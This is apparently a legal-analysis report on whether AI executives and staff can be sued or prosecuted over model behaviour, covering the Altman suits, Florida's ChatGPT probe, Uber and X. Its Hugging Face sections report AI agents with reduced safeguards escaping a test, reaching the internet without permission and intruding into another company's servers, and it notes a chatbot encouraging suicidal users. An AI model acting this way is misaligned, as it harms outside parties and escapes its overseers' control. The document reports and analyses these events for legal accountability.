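One of the judge's reasons could still matter to Altman. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the defendants knew or should have known about, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of him attacking his mother. A warning that ChatGPT could deepen a user's despair might therefore help one estate more than the other.

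Altman lives in California, so in these cases he cannot easily raise the objection to jurisdiction that the Character.AI founders raised in Florida. If the courts apply California law, the plaintiffs can also rely on *Frances T.*, under which a director can be liable for negligently ignoring a known hazard.

### Florida and Texas

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, in a civil case separate from its criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, nine of them against both Altman and the company. Four of the nine are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other five are negligence, gross negligence, public nuisance, strict liability for defective design, and strict liability for failure to warn. The tenth count, fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone.

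That is almost the reverse of the federal case against Zuckerberg, where the plaintiffs accused him of concealment but not negligent design. A Florida judge may therefore have to decide whether taking part in decisions about a product can make a chief executive liable for its dangerous design, a question the federal judge did not decide.

The complaint contains many statements about Altman, but only some of them describe a decision that could have hurt a user.

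| Allegation about Altman | What it concerns | What the complaint leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| He overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | A personal decision | Who asked, when, and which danger they feared |
| He chose which ChatGPT features went into production | Personal decisions, described generally | Which features he approved knowing they were dangerous |
| In December 2022 he told the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features, some of which it had not | A statement to the board | How the statement led to an injury |
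| In 2023 he said a model needed no safety review, citing legal advice that the general counsel did not recognise | A statement to a colleague | Which model it was, and whom it harmed |
| He promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | A statement to the public | A user who relied on it and came to harm |
| He "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful conduct | His position | Any particular act |
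| Colleagues at his earlier companies found him deceptive | His character | Any connection with ChatGPT |

The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff is the strongest, and the Raines and Adams's estate make much the same claim. If it is true, Altman took part in the decision to release GPT-4o when he did. A jury would still have to find that decision negligent, and a request for more time is weaker evidence than a warning about a particular hazard, which the president in the sawmill case behind *Frances T.* had received.

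Florida quotes a member of OpenAI's preparedness team who said the testing had been "squeezed". But that team looked for catastrophic risks. If its concerns were about hacking or biological weapons, its objections would not show that Altman knew ChatGPT might encourage a suicidal teenager.

Linking Altman's decision to particular injuries is also difficult. The complaint names five people who used GPT-4o, including Raine, but the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 is not among them. It also cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about an update in April 2025, almost a year after the launch Altman is accused of rushing.

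Much of the complaint's account of Altman's behaviour comes from press reports, especially a New Yorker article of April 2026. The complaint cites no document or witness for the claim that he overruled the safety staff. It does cite court testimony by Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying". In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person". Testimony about his honesty could affect whether a jury believes him, but it can't replace evidence about the release.

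The consumer protection claims are probably a greater threat to Altman than the negligence claims. Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to federal courts' interpretations of the FTC Act. Under the FTC's test for individual liability, a chief executive can rarely deny having authority to control the practice, so the dispute would mostly be about what Altman knew.

Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted only 10,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

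The strict liability counts against Altman look weakest because OpenAI, not Altman, supplies ChatGPT. He could also contest jurisdiction, although Florida has at least tried to base it on his own decisions. Garcia's lawyers did not try this with the Character.AI founders.

Texas also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), Attorney General Ken Paxton brought two claims in Collin County, one under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the SCOPE Act, which is meant to protect children online. He accuses the defendants of failing to warn users, checking ages inadequately and misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and reliability. Several phrases quoted from his petition, including "a web of deceit", also appear in Florida's complaint.

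The petition opens with a remark attributed to Altman in 2015, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Florida quotes it too. The remark predates ChatGPT by seven years and shows what he thought about AI in general rather than what he decided about this product.

The Deceptive Trade Practices Act, like Florida's law, directs judges to federal decisions about the FTC, so Altman's authority over OpenAI could count against him in Texas too. The SCOPE Act may be harder to apply to him because its duties fall on whoever owns or operates a digital service, which more naturally describes the company than its chief executive.

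OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Texas Tribune's request for comment. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that the company competes with Elon Musk, who was supporting Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. This is a reason not to treat the filing itself as evidence, though it has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. No court appears to have ruled on Altman's liability in either state.

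### Suits that name no executive

The suits that California and four nonprofits filed in November 2026 name no executive as a defendant. Leaving executives out usually makes a case simpler, because the company is liable for its employees' carelessness and the plaintiff does not have to prove which person made the decision. The company also normally has far more money than its chief executive, and it can't argue that someone else made the decision.

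A plaintiff who sues only the company puts less pressure on the defense to settle, and the court cannot order an executive who is not a defendant to pay. But the plaintiff can still demand the executive's emails and question the executive under oath. If that evidence shows the executive ignored a specific warning, the plaintiff can ask the court to add the executive as a defendant, provided the deadline for suing has not passed.

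## Could anyone at an AI developer be prosecuted for what a model does?

Yes, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the person had the mental state the crime requires, and the model's behaviour cannot substitute for that. No American prosecutor appears to have brought such a charge as of early December 2026. Two events have made the question practical. Florida is investigating OpenAI because a man accused of a mass shooting had been talking to ChatGPT. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to.

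### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors later read conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom the state identifies as the gunman. In spring 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

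ChatGPT is not a person, so Uthmeier needs another defendant. His theory is accomplice liability, criminal guilt for intentionally helping or encouraging another person's crime. In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The state's standard jury instruction requires proof that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen, and did or said something that was meant to bring it about and did so.

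If a human had written ChatGPT's answers to Ikner, a jury might decide that the answers helped him. But no OpenAI employee chose those answers, and Uthmeier's announcement did not suggest that any employee wanted a shooting. Charging the company instead would raise the same problem, because a company's intent has to come from someone who works for it.

An employee who read the messages beforehand, feared an attack and decided not to call the police would have made a terrible decision, but would still not have wanted the attack to succeed. The US Supreme Court distinguished between knowing about a crime and wanting it to happen in Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos (2025). Mexico had accused American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The justices had little doubt that some such sales took place and that the makers knew it, but they unanimously held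 that Mexico had not alleged enough to show that the makers wanted those sales. That was a civil case under federal law, so it does not bind Florida's courts, but Florida's jury instruction sets a similar standard.

Uthmeier's prosecutors have shown some interest in individuals at OpenAI. They subpoenaed the company for organisation charts listing executives, directors, department heads or senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and for a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on those dates, with their departments and their titles or roles. Investigators can use such lists to find out who was responsible for dealing with violent users and whom to question, so the request does not mean that Florida has a suspect.

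Prosecutors also want OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. These might show that the company knew some users would be dangerous and did too little about it. That would be evidence of negligence or perhaps recklessness, neither of which makes anyone an accomplice. The published list of demands doesn't include internal emails or chat messages, where prosecutors would be most likely to find proof of what a particular employee intended.

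Rohrer (2026) reports in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* that the investigation was still open on 8 September 2026, when Uthmeier said he would push for new penalties. A prosecutor who was confident in the accomplice theory would have less need of a new law, though Uthmeier may simply want heavier punishments. Later that month he made a new filing in Florida's civil suit against OpenAI. Rohrer (2026) describes the filing in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* as an attempt to stop the company's development work. Florida does not appear to have charged anyone.

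### What OpenAI's staff knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

In the Hugging Face case, the agents' actions looked much more like a crime in themselves. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says a human who did what OpenAI described would probably have broken US hacking law.

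OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards so that they would refuse fewer hacking tasks. Developers have a good reason to do this, because they cannot measure a dangerous ability in a model that refuses to use it. But it left OpenAI relying on other controls to keep the models away from outsiders' computers.

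Some people at OpenAI had reason to doubt those controls. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to a paper about the test, published on 11 May by 16 researchers, including some from OpenAI. The paper documented that agents taking the test looked for weaknesses outside their assigned targets. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the Axios report on its technical findings describe several later warnings.

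| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's network | On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team made repairs and testing resumed; the leaders in charge did not know about the messages |
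| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed, by OpenAI's account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led to an investigation | Staff made the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day |

Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lawfare. OpenAI does not appear to have named the person who approved the test or said whether that person had heard about the warnings. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company's report for including almost none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether any one person knew both that the safeguards were off and that the agents had already reached the internet.

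California's civil suit over the intrusion describes the same events more harshly. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that the agents had escaped. In a criminal case, ignoring the signs would lead to a different result from missing them, because a person has to see a sign to ignore it.

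The two accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its published account, OpenAI says it found out from its own alert on 19 July and then notified Hugging Face. Investigators would need to settle this, because anyone who knew earlier and let the agents continue would be in a much worse legal position.

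### The hacking law, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A separate offence, which can carry up to five years in prison, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby "recklessly causes damage".

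The prosecutor would first have to show that a person accessed Hugging Face's computers. A federal appeals court considered what access means for AI agents in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026). Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued after telling the company to keep the assistant off its site. Judge Milan Smith noted that the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and concluded that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges thought Amazon would probably lose because the users had accessed its site through the assistant.

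OpenAI could not attribute the access to a customer, because it both made the agents and ran the test. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (Cooley, 2026) stresses that the ruling was preliminary and depended on its facts. Perplexity's servers communicated with Amazon only through the customer's own computer, and the judges left open whether a developer might be liable for an agent that was more autonomous or contacted a website more directly. OpenAI's agents were far more autonomous than a shopping assistant. A court could therefore find that OpenAI, as a company, accessed Hugging Face's computers. To convict an employee, it would have to attribute the access to that employee as well.

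Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove. Hugging Face had not agreed to the intrusion, and the agents' use of passwords that other people had exposed online did not make it lawful. OpenAI has published some of the agents' recorded reasoning, including the line "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human hacker had written that, a prosecutor would show it to the jury, but it proves nothing about an OpenAI employee who did not see it at the time.

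The case against individuals mostly fails for lack of intent. In 1986 Congress raised the mental state the Act requires from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee said it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. OpenAI's staff did intend the agents to break into the software that OpenAI had set up for the test. A prosecutor might compare them to a gunman who aims at one person and hits another, because the law treats him as having intended to hit the second. But the gunman was already trying to commit a crime. OpenAI was entitled to attack its own test software, so its staff had no criminal intent to carry over to Hugging Face.

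### Why recklessness does not fill the gap

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a link to outside networks creates a "plausible theory of recklessness" under the Act. That is a reasonable account of the risk, particularly after the warnings in May and June, but it omits part of the offence. The word "recklessly" applies to the damage, and the person must still have accessed the computer intentionally. The researcher who let the agents run could be reckless about everything that followed and still not meet the requirement of intentional access.

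A law might make it a crime to intentionally enter a neighbour's house without permission and recklessly cause damage there. A burglar who knocks over a lamp would be guilty. A dog owner who leaves the gate open, knowing the dog has got into the neighbour's house before, would not be guilty if the dog got in and knocked over the lamp, because the owner was reckless about both the entry and the damage but did not intentionally enter the house.

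Cohen and colleagues also rely on United States v. Morris (1991), the best-known case about a program that ran out of control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to show how weak the security of computer networks was. He tried to limit how often it copied itself but misjudged the rate, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. Morris argued that he was not guilty because he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court held that the law at the time required intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

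A prosecutor could cite the case to answer the argument that a program acted without further instructions. Morris gave his program no instructions after he released it, and he was still responsible. But he had designed it to enter other people's computers without permission, so the prosecution could prove that he intended the access even though he did not intend the damage. OpenAI says nobody at the company intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

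The other case that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limitation. In Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), a federal judge let a suit proceed over a remote software update that allegedly damaged systems in customers' cars. Porsche meant to send the update to those cars, whether or not it expected the update to damage them.

The law firm advises companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and who approved it. That is sensible, because a careful assessment is good evidence against recklessness. But a prosecutor could also use the record to identify the person who approved the decision, whom OpenAI's public account does not name.

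Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not change this analysis. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the intrusion. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the hacking law and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". That makes an investigation more likely, but only Congress can change the elements of the crime, and the order applies to access that is already illegal. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that companies may now face criminal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago".

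### Who at OpenAI could be guilty?

On the published facts, the people closest to the events each have a defence. The team that saw agents reach the internet in May could have been alarmed without expecting them to attack another company. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June were looking at activity on OpenAI's own network, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The leaders who resumed testing in July did not know about the earlier messages, according to OpenAI. The person who approved the reduced safeguards may have known how capable the models were without wanting them to enter somebody else's computers.

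The case could be strong if the facts were different. Suppose an engineer watched the logs on 12 July, realised that the agents were inside Hugging Face, and told them to continue in order to see how far they would get. From then on, the engineer would be intentionally using the agents to access Hugging Face's computers. If the engineer realised what was happening but only left the test running, a prosecutor could still argue that the engineer had adopted the intrusion, although the defence would answer that failing to stop something is different from doing it.

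California's hacking law might make such a prosecution slightly easier. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone or something else to do so, which fits a case where a person acted through software. The prosecutor would still have to prove knowledge. Someone who strongly suspected that the agents were inside Hugging Face and deliberately avoided checking the logs might count as knowing under the rule of wilful blindness.

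Each new incident also makes it harder for people at a developer to claim that they didn't know the risk. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that had left the tests connected to the internet. Staff who honestly believed that a test was isolated were negligent at most. A manager who runs a similar test in 2027 without checking the connection would find it much harder to deny knowing of the risk. Even that knowledge would not prove that the manager intended to enter a particular company's computers.

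OpenAI's executives may face more criminal risk from what they tell investigators than from what the agents did. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and sent Sam Altman 16 questions about it. Knowingly giving false answers to a Senate inquiry can be a federal crime, and prosecuting it would require no theory about AI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also announced a subpoena, which is addressed to the company even though the title names Altman. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, but refusing to hand over information is different from lying about it.

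### Can a model be an innocent agent?

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through somebody else. A man who puts poison in a medicine bottle and has an unsuspecting nurse give it to a patient is guilty of murder, just as if he had given it himself. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent. The *Model Penal Code* contains this rule, and federal law has a version for anyone who wilfully causes another to do a criminal act.

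An AI agent seems to fit the role of an innocent agent, since it can carry out the steps of a crime but cannot be guilty of one. If a user tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers, a court can treat the break-in as the user's own act. It should make no difference that the user did not choose each step, because a poisoner who tricks a nurse into giving a patient poison is guilty even though he does not choose how she gives it.

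The doctrine transfers only the act, which makes prosecution difficult. The poisoner is a murderer because he wanted the patient to die. A pharmacist who fills the bottle with poison by mistake has not committed murder, even though the nurse does the same thing and the patient dies in the same way. OpenAI's staff are much more like the pharmacist, because they set the agents to work but, as far as anyone has shown, did not want or expect the result.

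One objection to prosecution is that no human had a guilty mind. Most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, as Just Security explains. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* warns that existing law may therefore be inadequate when an AI agent misbehaves. As agents improve and need less instruction, there will be less evidence that any person intended what the agents did.

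One way around the objection would be to hold developers responsible for any crime that was a foreseeable result of their work. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli legal scholar, proposed a version of this in 2010. The rule would easily cover the Hugging Face intrusion, given the May paper. But courts would also convict people of intentional crimes when they had only been careless, which Congress tried to avoid in 1986.

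Another suggestion is to treat a model's pursuit of a goal as equivalent to intent. At argument in the Amazon case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. Even if the answer were yes, it would not help convict an employee, because nobody is guilty merely because a colleague or a tool had a guilty mind. English law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 was not drafted to cover the negligent or reckless release of a system that can do serious harm to computers, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether this should be an offence.

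### What if someone dies?

Involuntary manslaughter would avoid the problem of proving intent, because recklessness is usually enough. Florida's version covers a killing by "culpable negligence", which its courts define as reckless disregard for human life. If AI agents in a badly isolated test shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant the agents to access those computers.

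Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person was aware of a substantial risk to life and had no good reason to take it. A general warning that advanced AI may be dangerous would not be enough. If a manager had received a message that agents had already disrupted an outside company and that the next test used the same faulty controls, the evidence would come much closer to meeting this standard.

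The number of tests could matter too. Suppose each run has a one in 1,000 chance of disabling a hospital's systems. A manager might reasonably call that risk small, but if the manager approves 200 runs, the chance that at least one disables the systems is about 18%. A jury would have to decide whether to consider each run separately or the programme as a whole. It would also have to consider why the manager took the risk, since testing a model to find out how dangerous it is has more value than rushing it to market.

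Causation would be the other main dispute. In 2020 hackers disabled computers at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors investigated the unknown hackers for negligent homicide but dropped that part of the case because they could not show that the delay had killed her. They would have had the same difficulty if an AI agent had caused the outage.

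When a chatbot's user kills someone, causation is even harder to prove because the user chose to kill. American juries have occasionally convicted someone else despite such a choice. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter for the deaths of four students their 15-year-old son had killed at his school. They had bought him the gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them a violent drawing he had made, but they did not take him home. They knew about one particular boy and had a parent's legal duty to control him. An OpenAI employee who knew only that a few among hundreds of millions of users might be violent would be in a very different position, although the difference would be smaller for an employee who had read a specific threat.

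Words alone can also support a conviction. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for telling her boyfriend, who had stopped in the middle of a suicide attempt, to go through with it. If a chatbot gave a user the same instruction, no employee would have chosen the words or known who was reading them. The prosecutor would have to base the case on an earlier decision, such as releasing the model after tests had shown it encouraging suicidal users to kill themselves, and prove that whoever made that decision knew about the tests. The families suing Altman allege something similar in their civil cases, but a prosecutor would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

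### The French investigation of Elon Musk

French prosecutors have gone further than American ones in pursuing a company's head over an AI model's output. In 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, at first over its algorithms and later also over Grok, the chatbot built into X, which had produced posts denying the Holocaust and sexualised images of real people. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris office. Prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews that April, as the people who had managed the platform at the time. Such a summons is not a charge. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, spreading sexual deepfakes, and denying crimes against humanity. X denies wrongdoing.

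Differences between French and American law help explain the contrast with Florida. Some of Grok's alleged output, such as Holocaust denial, is criminal in France regardless of what anyone does with it afterwards. In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects Holocaust denial. ChatGPT's answers to Ikner matter to Florida's prosecutors only because of the murders that followed.

The second difference is that complicity in French law requires an accomplice to help knowingly with the crime, but not to want it to happen. France's highest court confirmed this in 2021, in a case about payments that the cement company Lafarge had allegedly made to armed groups in Syria. It held that a company could be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knew that such crimes were happening or about to happen and that its help made them easier, even if it only wanted to keep its business running.

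That standard would fit a case in which a chatbot keeps producing illegal images after its owner has heard about them. Grok's images were a public scandal by January 2026, so prosecutors could ask what Musk knew and what he allowed to continue. They would still have to connect him to specific help with specific offences. The French rule would make less difference in the two American cases, because nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew of Ikner's plan before the shooting, or of the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening.

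## Are engineers and researchers at risk, or only those in charge?

Engineers and researchers, like executives, are personally liable for what they did themselves. Injured people rarely sue them, because the company is a better target. In criminal cases, however, the only people convicted at a company have sometimes been staff below the top. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the only person convicted was the employee monitoring the car. When Uber hid a huge theft of data, the only employee convicted was its security chief, although he had told the chief executive about it.

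### Why injured people sue the employer

Suppose an engineer writing the control software for a household heater enters the wrong temperature limit and skips the test that would have caught it. If the heater burns a customer, the personal participation rule lets the customer sue the engineer for negligence.

Almost every customer would sue the manufacturer rather than the engineer, because the company has more money and nobody has to prove which person made the mistake. Many plaintiffs leave executives out of a suit for the same reasons. The employer would often have to reimburse the engineer anyway, so suing the engineer would usually get the customer the same money more slowly.

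Identifying the mistake would be especially difficult with AI because hundreds of people may have chosen a model's training data, adjusted its behaviour or tested its safety. A claimant who sues one researcher has to prove that this researcher's carelessness caused the harm, but the model might have given the same answer because of a colleague's choices.

Plaintiffs still have some reasons to sue employees. Adam Raine's parents, for example, included unnamed employees in their suit against OpenAI. The company may be insolvent. In the United States, plaintiffs who want to stay in state court may also sue an employee from their own state, because federal courts can generally hear a state-law claim only if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant.

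An employer that pays damages for an employee's carelessness can sometimes recover the money from that employee. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), the House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father, a fellow employee. The employer's insurers brought the claim in its name, and British insurers later agreed not to bring others like it except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. California's reimbursement law favours the employee.

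### Employees or professionals?

The law professor Bryan Choi thinks courts should pay more attention to the people who build AI. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he objects to rules based on a model's technical features, such as the computing power used to train it, because they distract from whether its makers were careful.

One approach is to treat engineers and researchers as ordinary employees. Their employers would share the liability and have good reason to insure against it and defend their staff, so the company would bear most of the cost. Courts would ask whether each person took reasonable care for someone in that job. Someone who designs models might need doctoral-level knowledge of machine learning, while someone who cleans data might not. Following industry practice would not be enough if the whole industry was careless. Choi's main worry about this approach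 is that companies could avoid responsibility by giving the work to contractors.

The other is to treat them as professionals, like doctors and lawyers, whom courts judge by the customs of their field. A doctor who follows a recognised school of thought has taken enough care, even if most doctors disagree with it. AI professionals would probably need their own malpractice insurance, which did not exist when Choi wrote. They might also need a licence, though he does not think one is essential.

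Professional status would protect researchers in some ways and expose them to more liability in others. A researcher could defend an unusual safety test by showing that a respected group of colleagues also used it. But the rule that usually blocks negligence claims for purely financial losses does not apply to professional malpractice, so a business that lost money because of a badly built AI system might be able to sue the person who built it.

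Licensed engineers have a stricter form of professional responsibility. In the United States, a licensed engineer normally has to sign and seal the structural plans for a large building, so a named person answers for them. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A late design change had doubled the load on some of the connections, and the engineers had not checked whether those connections could bear it. Prosecutors did not charge anyone, but Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. Neither could shift the responsibility to the steel company that had asked for the change.

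AI models do not need a licensed engineer's seal. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, and the organisation that runs the national licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people took it.

The main objection to a professional standard for AI is that the field has not settled on one. A structural engineer can check a connection against a building code. But Choi points out that the US government's framework for managing AI risks leaves the choice of safety thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts disagree on how to measure the risks. A jury would struggle to decide which tests a competent researcher should have run.

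Choi argues that this objection supports the professional standard, since courts defer to custom in medicine precisely because doctors disagree. He also thinks AI developers may come to agree on more than other programmers have, because there are few of them and they use similar methods. But where there is little custom, deferring to it would protect almost everyone except people who did something obviously unacceptable. The leading developers could also set a low standard for themselves while competing to release models quickly.

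Choi himself prefers strict liability in the near term, according to a Jotwell review of his longer article, *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024). Sharma (2025) wants AI engineering to become a true profession with institutions that govern its members, and doubts that a new standard of care would change much without them. American courts have generally refused to recognise malpractice claims against programmers, so an AI researcher sued today would probably face the ordinary test of reasonable care.

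### The driver of Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to take over if it failed. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle.

The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, or recognize that she was moving into its path. Uber had turned off the car's automatic emergency braking and was relying on the driver. Vasquez was looking down. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat playing the show while she read work messages on another phone.

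The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. But it also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

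The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to bring charges. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the case to the local prosecutors and recommended that an expert work out what the driver could have seen, because the crash video probably did not show this accurately.

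In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, a more serious fault than the criminal negligence required for negligent homicide. But endangerment carries a lighter penalty because prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death.

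Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, emailed a warning to the head of the self-driving division, other executives and lawyers. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, as Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*.

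Such an email could be valuable evidence against an executive who received it. A prosecutor would still have had to show that the executive understood the danger to life, had the power to stop the tests or make them safer within five days, and was at least grossly careless in failing to do so. Polk's letter mentions no executive. The case against Vasquez was much simpler because, as the prosecutor told the judge, she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

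*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. AI developers employ people in similar positions, such as on-call staff who watch for alerts while AI agents run. If an agent killed someone, the employee who could have stopped it would be an obvious suspect, even if managers had designed the test badly. Someone who investigated an alert and misjudged it would still have a much better defence than someone who was not watching.

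### Joe Sullivan and the hidden data breach

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on computer crime, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The FTC was investigating the company's data security after a 2014 breach, and Sullivan gave the agency sworn testimony in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that Uber had been hacked again, in much the same way. The hackers had copied about 57 million records of users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

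According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*, Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". His team found the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken data. Sullivan hid the breach from the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about it in 2017, Sullivan told him the hackers had not taken data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

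In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, the crime of knowing about someone else's felony and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

In July 2022, Uber admitted that its staff had concealed the breach, and prosecutors agreed not to charge the company. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* gives several reasons, including the new management's prompt disclosure and the company's cooperation in the case against Sullivan. A company may therefore not be on the side of an employee under investigation. Its lawyers represent the company, which can choose to give prosecutors whatever the employee has told those lawyers.

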